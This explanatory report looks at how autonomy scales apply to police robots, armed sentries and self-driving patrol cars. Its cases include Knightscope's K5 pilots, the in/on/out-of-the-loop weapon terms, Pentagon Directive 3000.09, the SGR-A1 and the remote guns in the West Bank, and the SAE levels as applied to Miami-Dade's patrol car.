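New York's subway pilot is harder to judge. The Department of Investigation dates it from September 2023 to February 2024, somewhat later than Governing does. The K5 patrolled a fixed route through the Times Square station from midnight to six in the morning, always with a police officer. The San Antonio Report says that New York cut the pilot short after it had to assign officers as chaperones. But Mayor Eric Adams had announced the escort on the first day, when he also said the pilot would last two months, and the pilot ran for more than four.

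Because an officer escorted the K5, New York never tested its main selling point, the ability to patrol without one. In use, the robot was under supervisory control, with one officer for one robot, whatever level it could have reached alone. The department's investigators asked the NYPD for records of the outcome and received none. Their only document from the pilot was a deployment plan dated two weeks after the pilot began.

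### Why the level didn't predict the result

A level records who is assigned a function, regardless of how well they perform it. The airport's K5 would have had the same level for moving even if it had reached every alarmed door promptly.

Earlier accidents show the same thing. In 2016 a K5 at a California shopping center ran over a 16-month-old child's foot. Knightscope apologized for a "freakish accident" and said that the robot had veered to avoid the child and that the child had run backwards into it. The next year, a K5 that was driving itself in Washington, D.C., failed to detect a set of steps and drove into a fountain. The Department of Investigation notes that Knightscope was claiming on its website at the time that its robots could guide themselves through "even the most complex environments".

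The same caution applies at the low end of the scale. Switching on obstacle detection raises Spot from level 2 to level 3, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions. Boston Dynamics warns that Spot can hit people or objects even with detection on, and tells users to keep everyone at least two meters away.

Poor performance can go unnoticed at a high level of autonomy because nobody is there to see it. An operator who steers a robot into a wall knows at once, but if software wrongly closes an alert at three in the morning, the police may not find out until a car owner reports a broken window. The more a police force hands over to a machine, the more it needs another way to measure the machine's performance, such as staging incidents and counting how many it detects.

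### Knightscope's reply

Li declined to answer Proof News' questions about the ended programs, but wrote that technology "cannot do everything — and neither can people", and that the combination can be powerful. Knightscope acted on this in 2026 by buying Event Risk, a security-guard firm. It wrote in *Why Our Security Agents Are Owners* (2026) that "The human IS the loop". Bosch (2026) reports in *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges* that executives were still explaining the mix of robots and guards to investors that November.

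This reasonably answers the complaint that a robot cannot calm an argument or make an arrest. It doesn't address the problems in San Antonio, where the plan already included people and the robot struggled with its own tasks. It also stretches the word "autonomous", because Knightscope's "Autonomous Security Force" includes armed guards, remote analysts and a supervisor, and people perform four of the seven levels.

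The Star-Telegram reported that Li defended the technology in the San Antonio case and suggested that customers had used the robots outside their recommended scope. Knightscope now describes the K5 as built for "structured outdoor environments" such as parking lots and campuses, which is quite different from answering door alarms in an airport. But the company itself had signed the contract and announced the deployment, and the Department of Investigation cites an earlier brochure titled "K5 Outdoor/Indoor Use".

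Li's general point still has support from outside the company. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Proof News that AI decision systems do well in narrow circumstances but can perform "miserably" in situations their training data didn't cover. A robot might therefore drive itself reliably around a parking lot but get lost in an airport, even though its autonomy level is the same in both places.

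## What do in, on and out of the loop mean, and where do they put a robot sentry?

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe who controls one action by a machine, most often a shot. If a soldier is in the loop, a watchtower gun that detects a man climbing a fence must wait for the soldier to approve the shot. If the soldier is on the loop, the gun fires unless the soldier stops it. If the soldier is out of the loop, the gun fires too soon for the soldier to intervene.

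### From air force plans to a campaign against killer robots

The "loop" is the cycle of taking in information, making a decision and acting on it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a military version with four steps (observe, orient, decide and act) and notes that one measure of a machine's autonomy is how little it depends on people at each step.

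The US Air Force forecast that people would increasingly be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", watching machines carry out some decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, quotes this forecast as a warning and defines three terms. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input.

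Human Rights Watch wanted to ban "fully autonomous weapons", a term it applied to out-of-the-loop weapons and to on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that the person makes no practical difference. Including the second group would prevent a manufacturer from avoiding the ban by adding a stop button that nobody could press in time. But Human Rights Watch did not specify how much supervision is enough.

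The C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, shows why a threshold would help. According to a US Army publication quoted by Human Rights Watch, an operator certifies each target, which would put the operator in the loop. Peter Singer, who writes about robotic warfare, described the operator as having only a veto and half a second to use it. By his account, the operator is on the loop in theory, but has so little time to intervene that they are effectively out of it.

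### The Pentagon's categories

Two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which Human Rights Watch (2013) called the first policy by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The 2023 edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has three main categories:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
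- An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that also lets an operator step in and end an engagement.

In a briefing paper on the first edition, Human Rights Watch (2013) matched "on the loop" with the category the Pentagon then called "human-supervised". It matched "out of the loop" with "autonomous", but noted that the Pentagon's term also covers supervised weapons. Just Security's 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with "semi-autonomous".

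These categories match the loop terms only roughly. An operator-supervised weapon must let the operator intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which could mean a chance to stop the first shot or only the tenth. The semi-autonomous category is also looser than "in the loop" suggests, because an operator can select a whole group of targets with one decision. Just Security gives the example of drones sent to attack a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes before launch. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the operator's decision still covers a lone tank that the drones find nearby.

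The group must at least be a particular one, since the directive excludes general classes such as a model of tank. By the same reasoning, a robot sentry with a standing order to shoot anyone who crosses a fence would be an autonomous weapon, because the person who gave the order set only a rule and left the machine to select whom to shoot.

The directive does not ban such weapons, though people often misread it that way. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2013 that the directive required, for now, a human "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the policy contains no such requirement and never uses the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 edition supports CSIS's reading. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of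 force", and it permits autonomous weapons that pass a special review. Three senior officials must approve most of these weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before anyone fields them.

Some supervised weapons can skip this review, including those that defend a base against urgent attacks by shooting at equipment such as missiles. A gun that selects people as targets doesn't qualify, even with an operator watching. The Pentagon therefore considers both a weapon's targets and its supervision, while the loop terms cover only the supervision.

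Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the January 2023 edition revised the policy without radically changing it, and called it an inadequate response to the risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest update to January 2023. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered a new update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 edition still appears to be in force.

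The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force, so it would apply to a robot that fires tear gas. It excludes unarmed machines, such as border surveillance towers. It binds only the Defense Department, so a city police force could buy an armed sentry without following it.

### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a British robotics professor who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, adapted Sheridan's ten levels into five levels of human control over targeting. The table shows roughly how they correspond to the other schemes.

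| Sharkey's level | Loop term | Pentagon category | Sheridan's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | In | Semi-autonomous or remotely operated | 1 |
| 2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | In | Semi-autonomous | 2 to 4 |
| 3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | In | Semi-autonomous | 5 |
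| 4. A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto the attack | On | Operator-supervised autonomous | 6 |
| 5. A program selects a target and attacks without a person | Out | Autonomous | 7 and above |

Sharkey's scale is most useful at the top of the table, where it divides "in the loop" into three levels. A soldier who has watched a man for five minutes and one who presses "approve" when a box appears around the man are both in the loop. Sharkey accepts the first and rejects the second, because people tend to approve whatever a machine proposes, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. He would accept level 2 only if the person deliberates before choosing.

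A US government delegation to United Nations talks, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, similarly said that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little if any judgment over the use of force. But while Sharkey wants a person to consider each target, the delegation argued that automation can itself carry out human judgment, for instance if commanders settle in advance where and when a weapon may attack.

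Sharkey's level 5 combines Sheridan's levels 7 to 9, which differ in what the machine reports afterward. Combining them makes sense for a single shot, since a report cannot undo it. If the gun fires repeatedly, a prompt report has some value because the operator can prevent the next shot.

### From war to policing

*Losing Humanity* judged weapons mainly by the laws of war, under which soldiers may kill enemy fighters but must spare civilians. Police officers must follow stricter rules. United Nations principles allow them to kill intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life. An officer therefore has to judge how dangerous a person is at that moment, which is harder to automate than checking whether someone is inside a forbidden zone.

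In 2025 Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic extended their case to policing in *A Hazard to Human Rights*. They argue that weapons that use sensor data to select people would threaten human rights, including the rights to life and peaceful assembly, in law enforcement as well as in war. The right to assembly matters more here than it did in 2012, because police use far more force against crowds than against snipers, and most of the force used on crowds is supposed to be non-lethal.

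Keeping a person in the loop doesn't answer every human-rights objection. In 2022 Omar Shakir, then Human Rights Watch's Israel and Palestine director, criticized remote-controlled guns in the West Bank as part of a "slide toward the digital dehumanization of weapons systems". The manufacturer says a soldier selects every target, but Shakir's complaint would apply even if that is true.

### South Korea's border sentry

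The SGR-A1, or SGR-1, is a stationary armed robot from the South Korean company Samsung Techwin. In 2010, South Korea installed some for testing along the Demilitarized Zone, which separates it from North Korea. Each cost $200,000, according to *Losing Humanity*. The robot's heat and motion sensors can detect a person two miles away by day and one mile at night. It then alerts a command center, where soldiers can talk to the person and decide whether to fire the robot's machine gun or grenade launcher.

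The sources broadly agree that the robot detects people by itself, but they disagree about whether it can also decide to fire. Samsung contends that it is a "human in the loop" system, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin's latest* quotes sales literature that calls it a "remote controlled system". Human Rights Watch accepted in 2012 that the robot could not fire without a human command, but also quoted a report in an engineering institute's journal that it "does have an automatic mode, in which it can make the decision".

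These accounts don't necessarily contradict each other, because a sentry could have an automatic mode that its owner never switches on. Just Security describes the same arrangement with the Altius, an attack drone that its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an "operator on the loop". In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator must make the final decision to attack, which would put the operator in the loop. The drone can apparently work either way, so the term depends on how its owner uses it.

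It is unclear whether the SGR-A1 guns on the border have the automatic mode, who can turn it on and whether South Korea has ever used it. The American directive doesn't bind South Korea, but it requires senior review for a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, even if the autonomous mode is never used.

The robot's current status is also uncertain. In 2022 the Associated Press listed South Korea among countries that had used remote-controlled guns, but it didn't name the model or say how many. The 2010 trial is still the best-documented deployment.

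Lawfare argues that the SGR-A1 would be valuable even with a human in the loop, because robots don't get tired or distracted as soldiers on watch do. Most of this benefit comes from automatic detection, so South Korea could have it without letting the robot decide to fire.

### The guns in Hebron and Al-Arub

In September 2022 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the army had installed a remote-controlled weapon above a roadblock on Shuhada Street in Hebron, a West Bank city. AURDIP, a French academics' association, reposted the report as *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*. The weapon can fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. The army said it would fire only sponge-tipped bullets during the pilot and did not plan to use live ammunition.

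By November, two turrets also stood over the Al-Arub refugee camp, according to *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Residents said the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in tear gas. The promise about ammunition in Hebron evidently didn't describe how the army would use the weapon elsewhere.

Both guns came from the Israeli company Smart Shooter, whose chief executive, Michal Mor, said that there is always "a man in the loop making the decision regarding the legitimate target". A soldier in a guard tower selects a person on a screen, chooses the munition and can lock the gun onto a particular part of the body. The soldier presses a button to fire, but the gun shoots only after software has assessed factors such as wind speed and distance.

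This description closely fits the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to track targets and time its own shots, as long as an operator selects the targets.

*Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes a system that "autonomously tracks and fires at targets", which would put the soldiers on or out of the loop. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, doesn't present the summary as its own view. The two news reports are better evidence, and both describe remote control. The summary may mix up the automatic tracking with the firing.

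Even so, the evidence that a person selects each target comes largely from the army and the company that sells the gun. People in Al-Arub said that the turrets fire without warning, and one student called them "even faster than the soldiers". A soldier in the loop could still approve shots quickly and without warning, so people facing the gun learn little from that phrase about how it will be fired.

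In Mor's account, the soldier approves the shot and the software then chooses when to fire, a delay that deserves more attention than the label. Suppose the soldier locks the gun onto a standing stone-thrower's leg and presses the button, but the man bends down to help a child before the gun fires. The soldier didn't approve a shot in that situation. The news reports don't explain how long the software may wait or whether the soldier can cancel the shot, and both would affect how much control the soldier has.

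It is also unclear whether soldiers or software find the targets. Smart Shooter's Smash Hopper, a remote weapon station, has "automated target detection", according to Lappin in *Smart Shooter announces lightweight remote weapon station*. Nobody has confirmed that this is the model in Hebron. If it is, the software might suggest people for soldiers to fire at, which would be level 2 or 3 on Sharkey's scale. If soldiers search the crowd themselves, the system would be at level 1. Mor could truthfully say "in the loop" in either case.

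The army described the guns as a test in 2022. It has not been publicly established whether the army has since kept them, moved them or taken them down.

### Which loop?

Much of the confusion about sentries arises because a machine can do several jobs before it fires, and a person may be in the loop for one and out of it for another. Firlej and Taeihagh divide a weapon into four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. They classify the SGR-A1's targeting as autonomous, because of its motion detectors, and its trigger as not autonomous. A fixed sentry doesn't travel, so the relevant jobs are in the table below.

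| Job | SGR-A1 | Guns in Hebron and Al-Arub |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a person | Robot | Unclear; software can at least track people |
| Choosing whom to fire at | Soldier, unless the reported automatic mode is on | Soldier, according to the manufacturer |
| Aiming | Unclear | Software, after a soldier locks on |
| Choosing the moment to fire | Soldier, unless the reported automatic mode is on | Software, after a soldier presses the button |

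"Targeting" is ambiguous here. Firlej and Taeihagh use it for a robot that picks out people with sensors, but the directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", which is more than detecting a person. A journalist who reads that the SGR-A1 has autonomous targeting could easily conclude that it decides whom to shoot.

The same problem would arise if police bought a robot sentry. A supplier might tell a city council that its sentry keeps a person in the loop, meaning that an officer approves each use of pepper spray. The council might assume that the officer also checks whether the sentry has identified the right person, even though the officer sees only a name and an "approve" button.

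### Ten seconds and three people

The terms also leave out how long a person has to step in. Suppose a police robot sentry fires pepper spray at intruders unless an officer vetoes it within 10 seconds. The officer needs 6 seconds to judge from the video whether someone is really an intruder. With one person at the fence, the officer finishes with 4 seconds to spare.

Now suppose three people appear at once. The sentry starts all three countdowns together, but the officer can check only one person at a time.

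| Person | Officer's check | Veto expires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 6 seconds | 10 seconds | The officer decides |
| B | 6 to 12 seconds | 10 seconds | The sentry sprays B with the check two-thirds done |
| C | 12 to 18 seconds | 10 seconds | The sentry sprays C before the check has begun |

The manufacturer would describe the officer as on the loop for all three people. Under the stricter definition, which requires that somebody be able to stop the action in time, the officer is on the loop for A but effectively out of the loop for B and C. The officer could still protect B and C by pressing "cancel" without checking them, but would be guessing.

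The number of people an officer can check is the veto time divided by the checking time, rounded down. Here, 10 seconds divided by 6 seconds rounds down to one person. Checking all three would require either a veto time of at least 18 seconds or three officers.

The officer can fall behind even when people arrive one at a time. If a new person appears every 5 seconds, the officer gets a little further behind with each check. The fifth check ends 30 seconds after the first person appeared, just as the time to veto spraying the fifth person runs out. The sixth check would end at 36 seconds, one second after the sentry has sprayed the sixth person. A demonstration with one or two volunteers at the fence wouldn't reveal this problem.

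Real weapons can leave much less time. Germany's Mantis, which protects bases from incoming projectiles, can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the operator monitoring it can override it. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, waits for a command to fire, so its operator is in the loop but has to decide almost instantly. Haste therefore weakens both kinds of control, but Iron Dome does not launch if its operator hesitates, whereas a C-RAM still fires.

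Defending a base against rockets can justify such short times, because the rockets arrive in seconds and are not people. Someone at a police fence is usually slower and less dangerous. The directive also requires a weapon to stop or ask for more input if it cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended. A police force could apply the same rule to the sentry's queue, requiring the sentry to hold fire whenever the officer doesn't have time to review every warning.

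### What the person can see

The six-second check depends on the officer having a clear picture. An SGR-A1 operator watching someone a mile away at night may be judging a warm shape on a thermal image. More time to veto doesn't help much then, because the missing information may never appear on the screen. The airport official in San Antonio who could not read badges through a K5's camera had the same difficulty, with far less at stake.

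The screen can also influence the officer's decision, even though the officer is in the loop whatever it shows. If the software draws a red box around a man and labels him "armed", the officer starts from the machine's conclusion and has to find a reason to reject it. With plain video, the officer has to notice the object in the man's hand and decide what it is.

The Pentagon's directive is better than the loop terms on this point because it requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, that give feedback on the system's state and that clearly show which actions belong to the operator and which to the machine. It doesn't set a minimum picture quality or a minimum time. An evaluator could still use these requirements, but not the phrase "on the loop", to fail a sentry that has a veto button and an unreadable screen.

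### Why the terms survive

Defenders of the loop terms can reply that a vocabulary for public debate should be short and focus on the most important decision, which for an armed sentry is whether to use force against a particular person. The Pentagon puts its main boundary in nearly the same place. According to Just Security, the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on who selects the target. A weapon that detects, tracks, ranks and aims at targets by itself can still count as semi-autonomous.

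This focus protects the public from the common sales tactic of answering a question about force with facts about something else. If a town asks whether an officer is in the loop for every use of pepper spray, the supplier should answer yes or no, rather than describe how well the sentry avoids false alarms.

The difference between "in" and "on" also has large practical effects. If the sentry in the example needed approval instead of allowing a veto, it would not spray B and C until the officer had checked them, even with the same officer, camera and six seconds per check. It could take up to 18 seconds longer to stop a real intruder, but few police forces could show that pepper spray is too urgent for that delay.

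The defense is weaker for claims that a person is on the loop, because those depend on how many warnings arrive and how quickly the person can check them. Claims that a person is in the loop hold up better, because the robot doesn't spray anyone if an overworked officer does nothing. They fail when the officer approves everything the robot proposes, which a police force could check for in its records. If officers have approved 500 proposals in a row, half of them in under two seconds, the force has good reason to doubt that the officers are making the decisions.

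## Do the driving levels fit a police vehicle?

The SAE levels, which run from 0 to 5, suit a police vehicle's driving but don't cover its police work. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016, defines the levels. SAE took most of the scheme from a 2013 report by Germany's highway research institute, added a top level for full automation and published the first edition in January 2014.

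The 2021 edition still appears to be the latest. Work on a replacement began in August 2023, according to the German standards institute DIN's project page, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. In September 2026, a British catalog listed the technically equivalent international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review.

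### What the levels cover

J3016 grades the automation of the "dynamic driving task", the real-time work of driving in traffic. This includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning maneuvers such as overtaking, and using lights, signals and the horn so that others notice the vehicle. It doesn't include deciding whether, when and where to go, or by which route.

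A system counts as driving automation only if it performs part of the driving continuously. Automatic emergency braking acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's job, so a patrol car with no other automation is still at Level 0.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
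| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The last column refers to the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. "Level 4" means little without a statement of such conditions. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while driving a Level 3 car in rain and mixed traffic is a much harder task for the system. SAE therefore treats the levels as categories, without ranking them by merit or sophistication, and rejects fractional levels such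 as 2.5.

A Level 5 vehicle has no designed limits on roads or weather, but it only has to match a typically skilled person driving an ordinary vehicle. Police officers train for harder driving than that, including pursuits, so a patrol car could meet Level 5 without being able to carry out a pursuit.

### Who takes over

Levels 3 and 4 differ in who handles the fallback when the system fails or leaves its design conditions. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over but doesn't have to watch the road. If the system encounters something it cannot handle, such as a crash scene, it alerts the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person then either drives on or brings the vehicle to a safe stop. They must also react to an obvious failure, such as a burst tire, even without an alert.

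At Level 4, the system must be able to reach a safe stop by itself whenever it needs to, perhaps by pulling onto the shoulder and turning on its hazard lights. It may prompt someone to take over driving, but it cannot depend on them doing so. A system that can pull over by itself on some roads within its domain but needs a person on others is still at Level 3.

Suppose a deputy in a Level 3 patrol car is reading a report when the car reaches a crash scene. The deputy may have only a few seconds to look up, take in the scene and start driving. In a Level 4 car, the deputy could finish the report or even be asleep. If the deputy gets out to talk to a witness and sends the car around the block, somebody else would have to be ready to take over remotely at Level 3, but not at Level 4.

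### Features, roles and words to avoid

A level describes the driving feature that is switched on, not the vehicle. One car might have Level 1 cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 4 feature for parking. With all of them off, it is at Level 0. A patrol car could drive a downtown loop at Level 4 and return to the station at Level 0 with a deputy at the wheel.

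The level also depends on the roles the designers gave the person and the system, regardless of how well either performs them. Someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still supposed to take over. A feature designed for Level 5 doesn't drop to Level 4 when it encounters a road it cannot handle.

SAE advises against the words "autonomous", "unmanned" and "robotic". "Autonomous" obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help, and some people reserve it for Level 5 while others apply it to every level. "Unmanned" doesn't distinguish a vehicle that drives itself from one that a person steers from elsewhere. "Robotic" could describe almost any automation. Miami-Dade calls its vehicle the Police Unmanned Ground vehicle, although an officer is to sit behind the wheel during the pilot program.

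### Miami-Dade's "Level 3" car

The Miami-Dade car is a converted 2022 Ford Explorer with driving technology from Perrone Robotics, a Virginia company. The sheriff's office calls it the first autonomous patrol car that an American police force has formally deployed. Before that, Dubai introduced self-driving patrol cars in October 2023 and Beijing began testing them in January 2024, according to Police Chief Magazine's *AI on Patrol*.

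The Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office staff newsletter *Looking Back, Moving Forward Together* describes the car as Level 3 because it drives itself while a deputy stays aboard as a "safety driver". Future versions could move to Level 4, "where the vehicle is fully unmanned".

J3016 assigns levels by the job the designers intend a person to have when the finished system is driving, not by the number of people in the car. The deputy's presence is therefore compatible with at least four levels.

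| What the deputy is there to do | SAE level |
|---|---|
| Drive, with no automated driving switched on | 0 |
| Watch the road and correct the system, as every user of the finished product must | 2 |
| Take over when the system asks or something plainly breaks | 3 |
| Supervise during tests of a system designed to need nobody | 4 |

"Safety driver" usually means someone who supervises a car during testing, which best fits the bottom row. SAE says that a feature designed for Level 4 doesn't become Level 2 just because a test driver has to supervise it, and by the same reasoning it doesn't become Level 3. If Perrone designed the system to handle its own fallback, the car is already at Level 4 with the deputy aboard. If Perrone designed it to hand over to the deputy on request, Level 3 is correct, but then the finished car wouldn't need a deputy to supervise it.

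Under J3016, the manufacturer of a driving feature determines its level, so a statement from Perrone about who handles the fallback would be better evidence than the sheriff's newsletter.

The present car's capabilities are also unclear. Anthony Grubisic, a partner at the Policing Lab, said that a later phase "will include full control of steering and braking", according to WLRN's *Nation's first autonomous police vehicle is getting ready for Miami-Dade service*. This could mean that the present car lacks full control and so has no Level 3 feature. He may only have meant that the later car will use this control without an officer in the driver's seat.

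The car was still not in the field in January 2026, when a sheriff's spokesperson said that it would start appearing at community events once deputies finished their training, and that the pilot had no end date. *When the patrol car drives itself*, an essay by Cardona, a California police captain, calls it a 12-month pilot, which would have ended around October 2026 if it began with the launch. The spokesperson is the more direct source. It is unclear whether the car has started patrolling since January 2026.

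### Taking the deputy out

An empty car isn't necessarily at Level 4 either. Grubisic said that in the later phase an on-duty deputy could take control remotely, and the level would depend on what the car needs that deputy for.

If the deputy steers the car by video for the whole trip, SAE doesn't count this as driving automation. If the system drives but relies on the deputy to take over when it cannot continue, the car is at Level 3, even with nobody inside. The 2021 edition of SAE's standard explicitly allows this, provided the remote person can notice both the system's requests to take over and obvious mechanical failures. Noticing the failures may be hard, because a deputy at a desk cannot feel the car pull to one side when a tire bursts.

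The car is at Level 4 if it can always reach a safe stop without the deputy, though a person may still help it get going again. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed, which it does. The system is still doing the driving because the assistant only gives advice.

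The Policing Lab's stated aim of running the car without a driver at "Level 3 and Level 4" is therefore consistent with J3016, but the newsletter's use of Level 4 to mean an empty car is inconsistent with the standard.

The same question arises in Raleigh. *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* reported on October 2, 2026 that police chief Rico Boyce has proposed driverless patrol cars that would stream live video to the department's crime center. The cars would follow preset downtown routes, which narrows their operational design domain and makes Level 4 easier to achieve. But a Level 3 car with a remote deputy could drive the same routes.

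Raleigh could tell a Level 3 car from a Level 4 car by asking the supplier what happens if the car loses its data link and then reaches a street that firefighters have closed. A Level 4 car must be able to stop safely without help, while a Level 3 car depends on a person it can no longer reach. The Level 3 car might have an emergency routine that stops it in its lane, but SAE doesn't count that as fallback, and the stopped car could block a fire engine.

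### Design intent and road tests

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, objects to using design intent to judge the risk of a road test. The safety of a pedestrian crossing in front of a prototype depends on what its software can do that day and whether the test driver is paying attention, not on what the manufacturer hopes to sell in three years.

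The test driver can make a large difference to a prototype's safety. Suppose a prototype makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its test driver catches 99 out of 100, so that one gets through every 100,000 miles. If the driver is a deputy who also has to look at license-plate alerts, and so catches only 90 out of 100, one gets through every 10,000 miles. That is ten times as often, even though the SAE level is the same.

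SAE uses design intent partly for practical reasons. No set of tests can prove a feature's level, because a test can show that a car stopped safely 50 times but not that it always will. The manufacturer knows how it designed and tested the feature, so it is in the best position to declare the level. Users can then learn from the declaration what they have to do while the feature is on. If the level changed with performance, a deputy might not know from week to week whether it was safe to look away from the road.

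SAE also says that the levels do not rate performance. A feature can be classed as Level 3 because it sometimes relies on a remote person for fallback, but this does not mean it is unsafe.

This is a good defense of the levels as labels for finished products. It is weaker for prototypes, because SAE also recommends the levels for deciding which vehicles a law covers. If a state's testing rules began at Level 3, a company could avoid them by declaring its feature a Level 2 design, even if the car needed as much supervision as a Level 4 prototype. Koopman's objection is therefore strongest against lawmakers who use a design label to regulate tests.

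The label could mislead the deputy too. Someone who has learned that Level 3 users don't need to watch the road might reasonably check a plate alert while the car drives, which could be dangerous if the car is a prototype that needs constant supervision. A police force running a pilot should tell its deputies whether they must supervise, whatever level the finished car will have. To judge the pilot's risk, it would also need to record how often deputies intervene, how many miles the car drives and what else the deputies are doing at the time.

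### On the sidewalk

J3016 applies to motor vehicles on roads, including parking areas and campuses open to the public. It defines a motor vehicle as a machine designed to provide conveyance on public streets, roads and highways. The Miami-Dade car qualifies. A Knightscope K5 in a public parking garage is in a place the standard covers, but it is built to watch people, not to carry anything along a street. The standard does not cover a K5 on a sidewalk or in a subway station.

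A vendor who calls a sidewalk robot "Level 4" is therefore using an analogy, and so are people who grade drones on scales modeled on SAE's. The analogy has some value because it lets a buyer ask whether somebody must be ready to take over and what the robot does if nobody does.

SAE's safe stop is harder to apply to a robot that works among pedestrians. It is meant to reduce the risk of a crash, but a stopped robot can also get in people's way. A car can often pull onto the shoulder, while a robot that stops on a narrow sidewalk could force someone in a wheelchair into the street, and one that stops in a station doorway could block an exit. A vendor would have to define a safe stop for each site before "Level 4" meant anything there.

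"Level 5" is even harder to apply. On the road, it means driving anywhere a typically skilled driver reasonably could. The closest equivalent for a sidewalk robot would be going anywhere a person can walk, including up stairs and through crowds. A wheeled robot would not meet that standard because it couldn't climb the stairs. The vendor could choose an easier standard, such as going anywhere a wheelchair can, but it would then be using SAE's number for a scale it had invented.

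A robot that works only on sites its maker has mapped has a limited domain, so even by analogy it cannot be above Level 4. SAE makes an exception for legal and business limits, so a car that stays within the United States because its maker doesn't sell rides in Canada could still be Level 5. A robot that stays in one parking lot because it can't navigate elsewhere doesn't qualify for that exception.

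"Level 4" alone is also ambiguous, because it means something different on Sheridan's scale, on Knightscope's and on the robot scale by Beer, Fisk and Rogers. A vendor who means the SAE level should name the standard, describe the operating conditions and say who handles the fallback.

### Police work without a level

When a Level 4 patrol car passes a parked sedan, the driving system detects the sedan and steers around it, which is part of the dynamic driving task. The car's plate reader may also identify the sedan as stolen, but the SAE levels don't cover that task. The standard excludes even systems that warn a driver about hazards ahead, because a warning doesn't automate any of the driving, and a stolen car is not a hazard to traffic. The patrol car would still be Level 4 if the plate reader were wrong about one car in ten or if the police removed the reader.

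No driving level covers the choice of patrol route either. The Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office says software adjusts its car's routes using "risk terrain modeling", a method that estimates the risk of crime from the features of a place. The software also uses crime trends, input from officers and data from the agency's operations center. Grubisic told WLRN's partner site that the later, remotely supervised car would keep to predetermined routes. Both descriptions could be accurate if the software chooses among routes that people have already approved, but on their own they would give residents very different ideas of who decides where the car goes.

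SAE International acknowledges that software may plan routes and even select destinations for a driverless fleet, but it leaves these decisions outside the levels because they serve purposes that the user sets. This makes sense for a taxi, whose passenger says where to go. But a patrol car's route determines which neighborhoods see the police and whose plates the car records. Residents might well care more about the route than about who steers. A function profile for a patrol car should therefore divide moving into two entries, driving and choosing the route.

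Of a police vehicle's tasks, enforcement has the least to do with driving. The Miami-Dade car has a station that can scan fingerprints and faces, and a reader that can spot fake identification. If a later version mailed a ticket to every speeding driver it passed, its SAE level would not change.

The standard covers only some uses of emergency lights. The driving task includes lighting that makes a vehicle easier to notice, but police also flash their lights to order a speeding driver to stop. A Level 4 system might use the lights correctly to warn traffic around a crash, but that would not establish whether it should be allowed to pull someone over.

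The table compares two imaginary patrol cars with the same driving system.

| Function | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Moving: driving | SAE Level 4 | SAE Level 4 |
| Moving: choosing the route | A dispatcher chooses | Software chooses, using crime data |
| Detecting | Officers watch the live video | Software measures speeds and reads every plate |
| Deciding on a response | Officers decide | Software decides whom to ticket |
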